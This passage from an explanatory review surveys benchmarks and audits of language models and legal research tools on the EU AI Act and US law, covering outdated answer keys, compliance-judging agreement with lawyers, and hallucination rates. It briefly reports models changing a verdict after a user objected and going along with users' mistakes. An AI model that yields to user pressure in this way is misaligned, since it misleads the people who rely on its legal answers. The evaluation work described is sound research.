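At least one more of the ten most-failed questions has a doubtful answer key. The question is whether a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk must immediately take corrective action, investigate the causes, or do both. The answer marked correct is both. Pharos Labs answered that immediate corrective action is a separate duty, which arises only if the provider considers the system non-compliant. That follows the wording of Article 20 quite closely. Article 20(1) requires corrective action when a provider has reason to think that a system does not conform to the Act, while Article 20(2) requires an investigation when the system presents a risk. The key is also defensible, because Article 20(2) requires the provider to report any corrective action it has taken, and in practice a dangerous system will often be non-compliant.

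Some of the expected references also look doubtful. One question is about what the Act requires of AI systems that interact directly with people. The answer key lists Article 50(1), which covers this, and Article 50(4), which covers deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. None of the eight systems cited every listed reference in either mode. Because all eight missed the same reference, the mistake is more likely to be in the key than in their answers.

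Other failures reflect real gaps in the answers. The judge failed 39 of 48 answers to the gas-supply question, and the example printed in the paper omits Article 26. When asked what a deployer must do if a high-risk system may present a risk, Pharos Labs gave the right steps but left out how serious the risk has to be. It was also asked when a provider may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to correct bias in a high-risk system. It listed several safeguards but omitted the need to comply with data protection law.

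When asked to list the Act's risk categories, systems tended to include "limited risk" without explaining that the Act defines no such category, and the judge failed 33 of 48 answers. The systems most likely learned the label, which Tao and colleagues also use, from commentary on the Act.

Most of the mistakes the paper describes are omissions, but the test is better at catching omissions than false statements. The judge compares each answer with a short checklist. If a system meets all four criteria on the gas-supply question and then adds an invented reporting deadline, it still gets full marks for correctness and loses points only for length. So 89% of answers contained everything required, but the share that contained nothing false could be lower. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that systems with longer answers tended to be correct less often, but this is only weak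 evidence because they tested just eight systems.

The judge comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and LLM judges can favour models from their own family. The checklist format and the human check of 50 decisions limit how much this could affect the results. Regenold, a consultancy that advises companies on regulation, paid for the whole study and employs its authors. It has a commercial interest in how people see AI assistants, though it isn't obvious which way this would push the results. The published code lets others test their own systems. The study also tested no humans, so we don't know whether a compliance officer with an hour and a copy of the Act would score above 89%.

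### What the AI Omnibus did to the answer key

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, about three weeks before the last contestants took the test. Virgolin and colleagues deliberately left it out. They say their results may not carry over to the amended Act and that the benchmark will need routine updates. They don't say which questions the Omnibus affects, but readers can check some of them against the Official Journal.

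One question asks whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before 2 August 2026, and what happens with general-purpose AI systems. It was among the most-failed questions, with 36 failures out of 48. According to the answer key, the Act applies if the system is meant for public authorities or is part of the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X, such as its border databases. Pharos Labs mentioned public authorities but omitted Annex X.

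That part of the answer is still correct. The Omnibus did not change the paragraph on Annex X, and systems meant for public authorities still have until 2 August 2030. It did change the cut-off date for other systems. Under the original Article 111(2), a system first sold before 2 August 2026 was exempt unless its design changed significantly on or after that date. The amended version instead uses the date when the high-risk duties start to apply, which is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

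For example, a company first sells a CV-screening tool in 2025, only to private employers, and redesigns it in March 2027. The redesign would make the company subject to the high-risk duties under the version of the law used in the answer key, but not under the law in force today, because March 2027 is before the new cut-off. An answer that cites "significant changes after 2 August 2026" would match the key's version of the law but be wrong now.

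The correct answer to the second half of the question has also changed. A new Article 111(4), which also covers general-purpose AI systems, gives extra time for marking AI-generated content, so an answer based on the original Act would omit this extension.

At least three other questions rest on provisions that the Omnibus amended.

| Question | Provision in the key | What the Omnibus changed | Does the old answer still hold? |
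|---|---|---|---|
| When may a provider use sensitive data to correct bias? | Article 10(5) | Deleted; the rule is now in Article 4a and also covers deployers and other AI systems | The conditions do, the article number doesn't |
| Does an industrial robot with an AI safety module need a separate assessment under the AI Act? | Articles 43(3) and 71(1) | Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly | The conclusion probably does, the reason doesn't |
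| What is a regulatory sandbox, and who sets it up? | Articles 3(55) and 57(5) | Article 57(5) reworded; the Commission's AI Office may now set up a sandbox too | Mostly, but it is incomplete |
| Is a system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 fully covered? | Article 111 | New cut-off dates, and a new rule on marking AI-generated content | In part |

The robot example is the most instructive of these. Under the original Act, the maker of a robot did not need a separate assessment for the AI module, because Article 43(3) made the AI requirements part of the assessment that machinery law already demanded. Article 43(3) no longer applies to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. A model that has learned only the old law would probably still tell the manufacturer, correctly, that no separate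 assessment is needed, but it would send the manufacturer to the wrong law for the requirements. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found something similar in Thai cases, where outdated text often left the verdict unchanged but made the reasoning wrong.

The outdated answer about the sensitive data rule would also be wrong about timing. Article 10(5) was one of the high-risk provisions, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which already applies, so the CV-screening company can rely on it today.

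At least four of the 110 questions are affected, and the number could be higher because the paper prints fewer than 25 of the questions. Most of the printed questions still have the same answer. For example, the Omnibus did not change the definitions of risk in Article 3(2) or of general-purpose models with systemic risk in Article 51. A score on this benchmark is therefore still informative about most of the Act, but it is least informative about deadlines and transitional rules, which people are most likely to get wrong at the moment.

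### Systems that may have been marked down for being current

The answer key may also have penalised correct answers. Some systems were tested after 27 July, and the new wording was public well before then, because the European Parliament (2026) adopted a position on 16 June that corresponds to the final regulation. The instructions for the general-purpose systems required accurate answers about the EU AI Act but gave no date. If GPT-5.5 with web search based an answer on the amended Article 111, the judge would have compared that answer with the old law.

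Virgolin and colleagues don't report whether this happened, or on which days they ran the general-purpose systems. It can't have lowered scores much in easy mode, because GPT-5.5 scored practically the same there with web search as with RAG, and only web search could find the new law.

The RAG version did best in hard mode, but in real use it would be among the least reliable systems on the current deadline for a CV-screening tool. It used only a copy of the original Act, which was ideal for the competition because the answer key was based on the same text. A company that set up the same system in June and did not replace the document would now get the outdated deadline of 2 August 2026, in a professionally worded answer with a correct reference to Article 113.

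Updating the answer key would take some work but no new research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red, so someone could check which expected references the Omnibus changed. Grading the same systems against both keys would give the first real measurement of staleness in answers about AI law.

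No one has published an expert-graded test of language models on the EU AI Act so far. A 2026 study by Tsalera, Pagiatakis and Papadakis in *Future Internet*, cited by Virgolin and colleagues, compares models with and without RAG on 100 multiple-choice questions about the Act. This format makes grading simple enough to do without an LLM judge. It also makes the task easier, because a model only has to recognise the right option and never has to bring up an exemption that the user didn't know to ask about. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can judge a system's compliance, predates the Omnibus.

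There is even less evidence for the United States, where no published test appears to measure what models know about Colorado's AI law, old or new, or any other state's AI statute. A Colorado employer deciding how far to trust a chatbot on the 2027 rules has only results from other fields of law as a guide.

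## Judging whether a described system complies

A chatbot can know the AI Act well, as the best systems did in the competition that Virgolin and colleagues ran, and still be wrong about a particular product. Someone who asks "does this apply to my system?" needs the answers to five questions, and each answer depends on the ones before it:

1. What are the facts, such as the system's purpose, the people it affects and the date of its first sale?
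2. Is the user a provider, a deployer or something else, such as an importer?
3. Does the Act prohibit the system, treat it as high-risk, or neither?
4. Which duties follow from that role and risk class?
5. From what date do those duties apply?

The CV-screening company may well have built its tool on another company's language model. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the company that provides the finished tool is still responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. An employer that buys the tool is normally a deployer, but Nannini and colleagues explain that under Article 25 a company becomes the provider if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that starts ranking applicants with a general writing assistant could therefore take on a provider's duties without building anything.

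*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) warns that a product's name or its vendor's description can't settle these questions. The guide dates from October 2026 but still states the AI literacy duty in the wording that the AI Omnibus replaced in July.

Finding a system's risk class means answering several questions. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned these into an online decision tree and tested it with 78 employees of a large global company. The first questions are whether the Act covers the system and whether the system counts as AI. The next ones cover the prohibitions, Annex I, Annex III, the exemptions in Article 6(3) and the exception for profiling. Transparency duties are covered separately. The employees struggled with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations and examples helped them.

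The European Union's AI Omnibus has changed this step for some products by narrowing the definition of a safety component. An AI feature in a lift, for example, can be high-risk if it is a safety component. According to the Omnibus's preamble, a feature intended only for convenience or efficiency does not fulfil a safety function. A model that has learned only the original definition could wrongly classify a feature that shortens waiting times as high-risk.

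The last step also takes judgement. According to Cobalt's *digital omnibus on ai*, the Regulation does not clarify how large a design change must be before a system already on the market loses its exemption.

Errors accumulate over the five steps. If a chatbot got each step right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The real figure is unknown because no study discussed here measures every step.

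### Finding the facts in a system's documentation

The most recent test starts from real documentation. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) evaluated TERE4AI, an open-source tool that uses the Act as amended by the Omnibus, on a program that ranks CVs and another that analyses medical scans.

GPT-6 Astra read the documentation and proposed facts, each with a quotation. The software discarded any fact whose quotation did not appear in the documentation. A fixed script, not the model, then worked out the risk class, and GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of requirements for each system.

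Five AI ethics experts checked the results. A majority found all 15 proposed facts right, and all five agreed that the CV program was high-risk. They disagreed about the medical program, which also predicts body statistics from scans. The tool and three experts classed it as high-risk, but one expert considered it prohibited and another couldn't tell. A majority also rated nearly all of 37 sampled requirements correct, complete, clear and specific to the system.

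The facts the tool didn't find matter more for an ordinary user. The script can use 44 facts about a system, but 38 of them were missing from the CV program's three documentation files. TERE4AI lists the missing facts so a person can fill them in. A chatbot that reads the same files may give a confident answer without mentioning the gaps. *ContextLens* (2026) describes another safeguard, which makes a model work through questions about the user's role, later modifications and high-risk uses before it judges a case.

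The good ratings are encouraging but cover only two systems. The experts were ethics researchers recruited through the authors' network. They judged the requirements against the provisions the tool cited, so they could not easily notice a duty it had left out. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim legal compliance.

### Comparing models with legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* tests a later step, judging whether a high-risk system meets a particular article of the Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that such a judgement needs, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write it in three stages:

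1. The model invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and gas supply.
2. It received one article at a time and devised subtle ways in which each system could violate it. The articles were those on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15).
3. It wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit each plan, without saying whether the system complied.

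This produced 120 excerpts. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student then scored the excerpts, with three of them reading each excerpt. They first rated how realistic it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median rating was 4. They also rated the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and explained each score. The median of the three compliance scores became the reference for the models.

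One excerpt describes a traffic-hazard warning system trained mostly on data from wealthy city-centre districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the risks there. The developer had tried to correct this, with limited success, and warned users about the remaining problem. The experts scored the system's compliance with Article 10 at 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a 3 for much the same reasons.

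### How weighted kappa works

The main measure of agreement in *AIReg-Bench* is quadratically weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. The weighted version squares the distance between two scores, so confusing a 1 with a 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

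The chance value is the average squared difference when every score from the first rater is paired with every score from the second. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two models score four excerpts:

| | Excerpt A | Excerpt B | Excerpt C | Excerpt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model X | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
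| Model Y | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Both models match the experts on three excerpts out of four. Model X is one point off on excerpt B, so its average squared difference is 1/4 = 0.25. The chance value is 4.75, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/4.75 ≈ 0.95. Model Y is four points off on excerpt A, so its average squared difference is 16/4 = 4. The chance value is 5, so kappa is 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. Model Y rated as compliant a system that the experts considered a clear violation, and the weighting reflects the seriousness of that error.

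### Which models came closest

The table shows six of the ten models in the February 2026 version of the study. The other four had kappas between 0.70 and 0.73.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median expert | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
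| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median expert on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. When it disagreed, it was usually stricter, whereas GPT-4o and o3 mini were nearly always more lenient. A lenient model is riskier for a company, which may stop looking for problems once told that its system complies. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient, but its agreement with the experts fell from a kappa of 0.775 to 0.722.

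Further training on legal text did not guarantee better results. Saul-54B, an open model trained this way, reached a kappa of 0.596, lower than the weakest general model's, and its smaller version reached 0.183.

The experts did not fully agree with each other either. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two raters. This is moderate agreement, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. One expert was markedly stricter than the others and another was more lenient. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786.

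Gemini's 0.863 against the experts' 0.651 doesn't show that the model outperformed the lawyers. The experts' alpha reflects the full disagreement between individuals, while the models only had to match the median, which cancels out much of it. The median can also hide a real dispute. On one credit-scoring excerpt the experts gave 1, 5 and 5, making the median 5, so a model that agreed with the first expert would count as four points off.

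A fairer test in the same study is whether a model comes at least as close to the remaining experts as the expert it would replace. On the 60 excerpts used for this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. The best models were therefore about as consistent with the experts as the experts were with each other, but this is weak evidence of whether a court or regulator would agree with any of them.

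### What the test makes easier

*AIReg-Bench* did most of the five steps for the models. Every system was high-risk, every document came from the provider, and the prompt included the text of the relevant article. A user's question to a chatbot usually includes none of this information. Without the article's text, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654.

The documentation was also unusually explicit about flaws. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini not to create violations consisting of lies or missing details, so the traffic excerpt reports the gap in its data. Real documentation may omit such a gap, just as the files for the CV-ranking program omitted most of the facts that TERE4AI needed. The high scores show that models can weigh disclosed flaws, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would notice undisclosed ones.

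The experts may not have caught every planted violation. Only a third of the excerpts were meant to comply, yet 43% of the experts' scores were a 4 or a 5. Some violations may have been too subtle, or the experts may not have regarded them as violations.

The researchers describe their dataset as a snapshot of September 2025, and the AI Omnibus has since amended Article 10, one of the five articles tested. The models are also old. Newer ones may agree more closely with the experts, but the experts disagreed among themselves, which limits how much a higher score would mean.

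### Scenarios that a model both wrote and labelled

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the steps. Its dataset has four tasks: classifying a system's risk, finding the relevant articles, listing the obligations, and answering general questions about the Act. It contains 339 short scenarios, each with a role, an intended use, a type of system, its input data and a domain. The paper gives results only for risk classification and presents them as a demonstration.

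A RAG system built on Mistral Small 3.2 sorted the scenarios into four classes. For each class, precision is the share of the system's labels that match the dataset, and recall is the share of the scenarios in that class that the system labeled correctly. F1 combines the two, as it did for citations in the Thai study.

| Class | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
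| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The system recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios. The figures imply that it labelled most of the others "limited", so a company with a harmless product might look for transparency duties that it doesn't have. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it required a rationale covering privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, none of which determines whether Article 50 applies.

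Davvetas and colleagues attribute the low scores to the Act, which defines prohibited and high-risk systems but not the other two classes. This partly explains the scores, but the labels also have problems. The researchers based the "limited" class on Articles 50 and 10, although Article 10 sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also gave every scenario a single class, even though a high-risk system can also have transparency duties.

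A more basic weakness is how the scenarios were made. The researchers drew up flowcharts from the Act by hand, then asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to write scenarios for each class, and treated that class as the correct answer. One scenario labelled high-risk describes a system that "manipulates social media content to influence voting behaviour in an election", which the researchers concede might be prohibited. A classifier that called it prohibited would be marked wrong, even though that may be the better answer.

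The other labels may be no more reliable. In the published example of a prohibited system, which influences shoppers through hidden audio, the user is a provider. But the example's list of relevant articles includes Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess the effects on people's rights.

Some scenarios may also be too easy. The model that wrote them was told to include explicit violations based on the text of Article 5, and the hidden-audio system is labelled a "subconscious influence engine", so a model can classify it by matching words. Real companies describe the same product as personalised marketing, so someone has to work out what it does. Davvetas and colleagues checked samples themselves and call for validation by legal experts. Until that happens, the scores mainly show how well one model recovers the class that another model wrote the scenario to fit.

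### What users meet in public compliance checkers

Many companies will use a free online checker before they ask a chatbot or a lawyer. Tao and colleagues studied 12 of these tools. Eight are scripted questionnaires. Six of these choose the next question based on earlier answers, and two use a fixed list. Two other tools are conversational assistants, though one of them mostly follows a script. The study therefore describes the tools users encounter and does not measure how reliable language models are.

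The remaining two tools analyse technical material. One of them, COMPL-AI, tests whether a language model itself meets the Act's requirements, such as resistance to cyberattacks, not whether it can judge someone else's system.

The researchers wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a provider of a general-purpose model, an email spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each one into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

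The tools were better at naming a risk class than at explaining what to do about it. Ten of the 12 cover the prohibitions and the rules for high-risk classification, but only four or five cover each of the detailed requirements in Articles 9 to 15. None of the six branching questionnaires covers any of these requirements. Only three tools cover registration in the EU database. Naming the class is arguably enough for a checker that offers only that, but a company that stops there has completed at most three of the five steps.

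Only four of the eight questionnaires state the user's role in their reports. If the report leaves this out, an employer that uses a CV-screening system could read that the system is high-risk and start writing technical documentation, which is the provider's job, and overlook its own duty to monitor how the system works. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so misunderstanding a legal term at the start can determine the result.

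Tao and colleagues also measured how vague the reports were. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained wording that signals uncertainty or a condition. The share was lowest for CV screening (49%) and highest for the spam filter and the research model (73% each), which have the fewest duties under the Act. This is a rough measure, since a hedge can be correct. However, the reports often did not separate conditions that the law requires from doubts caused by missing facts.

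The advice was rarely practical. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not tell the user what steps to take. Most of those 168 restated a duty, which is useful to someone who did not know about it. But a small company that reads "you must ensure human oversight" does not learn who should supervise the system or when that person should be able to stop it.

In the study, researchers gave the same scenario to a custom version of ChatGPT running on two different models. With GPT-4o it wrongly called the system prohibited, and with GPT-5 it correctly called it high-risk. In another conversation, it first said a system was prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. These single examples can't show how often its answers vary like this. Still, a company should record which model it asked, on what date and with which facts, because the same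 assistant may give a different answer after an update.

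## Audits of legal research tools that use retrieval

Some commercial legal research tools search a database of statutes and court decisions, then write an answer with citations. These tools are a form of RAG, and their vendors have advertised them as a cure for hallucinations. Several teams have audited such tools since 2024, on US law but not on AI law. The results are better evidence of how the tools fail than of how often they would fail on the AI Act.

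### How chatbots did from memory in 2023

The usual baseline is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested chatbots that had no access to documents. It drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of US federal courts and set models 14 kinds of task about them. The easy tasks required basic facts, such as which court decided a case or which judge wrote the opinion. For harder ones, the models had to say whether the court had upheld the lower court's decision, or in what year the Supreme Court overruled one of its own cases. For the hardest, they had to state a case's central holding (the legal rule it stands for) or say whether two cases agreed. The models answered more than 800,000 queries.

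For nine of the tasks, databases of court records supplied the right answers. For the other five, the team asked each question twice, with the model's randomness turned up, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be true, but a model can also make the same mistake twice, so this method gives only a minimum:

hallucination rate ≥ (questions with contradictory answers) / (questions asked)

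The team first reported hallucination rates of 69% to 88% in *Hallucinating Law* (2024), an article for Stanford's AI institute, HAI. According to The Hill, the rate was 69% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 72% for Google's PaLM 2 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The final version of the study added GPT-4, at 58%. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed. They also made more mistakes about the Court's newest and oldest cases than about cases from the later 20th century.

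These figures do not describe current systems, because all four models date from 2023 and answered without search. Many of the randomly drawn cases were also obscure. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 invented no citations when it answered from memory in the Thai tests. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

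### The first audit of commercial tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters made similar promises. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the companies' products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. It compared them with GPT-4 without search.

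The researchers publicly registered 202 questions before the test so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, for example because a court had overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, and a separate grader who re-marked 48 answers largely agreed with them (kappa 0.77).

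The grading separated whether an answer was true from whether its sources supported it. An answer was correct if it was true and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question, and incorrect if it contained any false statement. A correct answer was grounded if its citations supported its main claims. It was misgrounded if the cited source did not support the claim or did not apply, and ungrounded if the citation was missing. The final labels combine the two:

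- accurate = correct and grounded
- incomplete = a refusal, or correct but ungrounded
- hallucinated = incorrect, or correct but misgrounded

If someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, a tool that answers "yes" and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the response is a hallucination even though "yes" is true. By this standard, a tool would also have hallucinated if it gave the CV-screening company the right date, 2 December 2027, but cited the AI Act as published in 2024.

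| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools, which supports the vendors' claim that retrieval helps. But the comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

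Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate largely because its incomplete answers did not count as hallucinations. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with roughly 45% for each of the two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's rate was also higher because its answers were longer, which gave them more room for error, and a single false statement makes the whole answer a hallucination.

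Hallucination rates were only slightly higher on questions that depended on place or time than on general ones. The tools also handled false premises well. One question was based on an outdated understanding of the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud statute Congress had since amended. Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the updated section, so retrieval can catch an amendment the user has missed.

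### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. It did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (LawSites, 2024) describes the content that Ask Practical Law AI searches as a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists. Emily Colbert, who manages the product, objected in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had not built it for research into statutes and cases, and had designed it to decline questions outside its own content. Her objection was fair and explains much of the 62% in the table.

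The researchers had wanted to test the other product. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then gave them access, in the days before publication by its account and afterwards by theirs. They ran the same questions on the product in late May and added the results. The product the company had recommended hallucinated about twice as often as the one it had complained about.

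Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suspected that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Both sets of figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions hard and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail across all real queries. Thomson Reuters' 90% describes ordinary use, but outsiders can't check it without the questions and grades. For someone asking about AI law, the harder questions are probably the better guide, since a third of them concern differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases and new developments.

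### What later audits found

The tools have changed a good deal since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025. No one appears to have tested these newer products on the study's 202 questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast, and that each evaluation measures something different.

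The largest newer audit of research tools is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025, the benchmarking company collected answers from ChatGPT with web search and from three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing where they came from. Practising lawyers also answered the same questions without generative AI.

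The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, all four products got between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were shorter and left out elements the graders expected. The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for sources on average, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the most current information, because it could search the open web while specialist products often search only their own databases. This matters for AI law, because those databases would have to be updated within days of a change such as the AI Omnibus.

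The figures of 33% and 20% don't show that hallucinations fell in a year, because the two studies scored answers differently. Vals AI gave two of three points for accuracy to an answer that reached the right conclusion with a minor factual error. Magesh and colleagues would have classed that answer as a hallucination. Vals AI was also lenient on the source errors that matter when law changes fast. A response could earn two of three points for its sources while citing a draft bill or a law that the legislature had since amended.

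A test like this can go out of date within months. One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written in March 2025, listed three states, including Colorado, and noted that Colorado's rule would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the tools' answers after that date. ChatGPT named the two states whose rules still applied but cited only an article. None of the specialist products found all three states or mentioned Colorado's repeal.

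Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* observed that the market leaders were absent from the audit. Vals AI tested products only with the vendor's consent and let vendors withdraw before publication, so weak products could be missing from the results. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals AI customer.

### Surveys of fifty states

An employer that uses AI to screen applicants in several US states needs to know which of those states regulate such tools, and how. LexisNexis and Westlaw both sell AI features that they say can compare the law of all fifty states within minutes. No one has tested these features on AI statutes, but researchers have tested them on unemployment insurance, another field where each state has its own version of similar rules.

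*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) introduces LaborBench, a set of questions about state unemployment laws. The questions come from the 2023 edition of a comparison that US Department of Labor lawyers compile by hand each year, which takes about six months and fills some 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho gave five models a search over state statutes and regulations. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered 68% correctly. Retrieval raised the F1 score by 0.18, but the result still fell far short of what a lawyer would need.

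Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, then put 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to the two commercial survey features and to STARA, a research system that some of the same authors had helped to build. STARA works more slowly and more thoroughly than a normal search:

1. It splits a state's code into provisions and keeps track of where each one sits in the hierarchy.
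2. It attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that a reader would need to understand each provision.
3. An optional keyword filter removes provisions that are clearly about something else.
4. A language model reads each remaining provision and decides whether it is relevant to the question.
5. The system gives a yes or no with its reasons and a citation of the statute.

Running one question through all fifty states takes about 50 minutes with parallel processing and over three hours without it. The table compares each system's answers with the official survey. A system with low precision gives many false "yes" answers, and one with low recall misses many correct ones.

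| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG system from the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial products made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, with 596 false positives, and did only slightly better than always answering "yes" would have. Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the provisions in the survey. In AI law, false positives would have an employer preparing for rules that don't exist. Missed provisions are usually worse, because they would leave the employer unaware of real rules, and nothing in the answer prompts anyone to check the missing state.

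Some of this comes from how the products take questions. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. On 24 test questions, Lexis+ AI was 66% accurate when it searched all the states at once and 83% accurate when it searched three at a time. A user with a short list of states would therefore do better to ask about a few at a time.

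More surprisingly, the official survey had missed many provisions. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the survey contradicted, and when the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of those answers were right. The survey listed ten states with laws on self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people start a business while they draw benefits. STARA found nine of the ten and five more, in California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington. For Michigan alone, the survey had missed nine provisions across 31 questions. Afane and colleagues blame differences in wording between states and rules buried in definitions. Some mismatches could also come from laws that changed after the survey's 2023 edition.

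These corrections raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but that figure is not comparable with the commercial products' scores because the researchers fully checked only STARA's disputed answers. Applying the same corrections to every system would probably raise Westlaw AI's score, since it answers "yes" to nearly every question, and lower Lexis+ AI's, since it would have even more omissions. The fair comparison uses the scores before correction, which were 83% for STARA and 58% and 64% for the commercial products. Those scores come from a team with a stake in STARA, although the published citations let others check its work.

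### Where retrieval goes wrong

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, then assigned the answer one or more categories of likely cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, or a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
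| The model reasoned badly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

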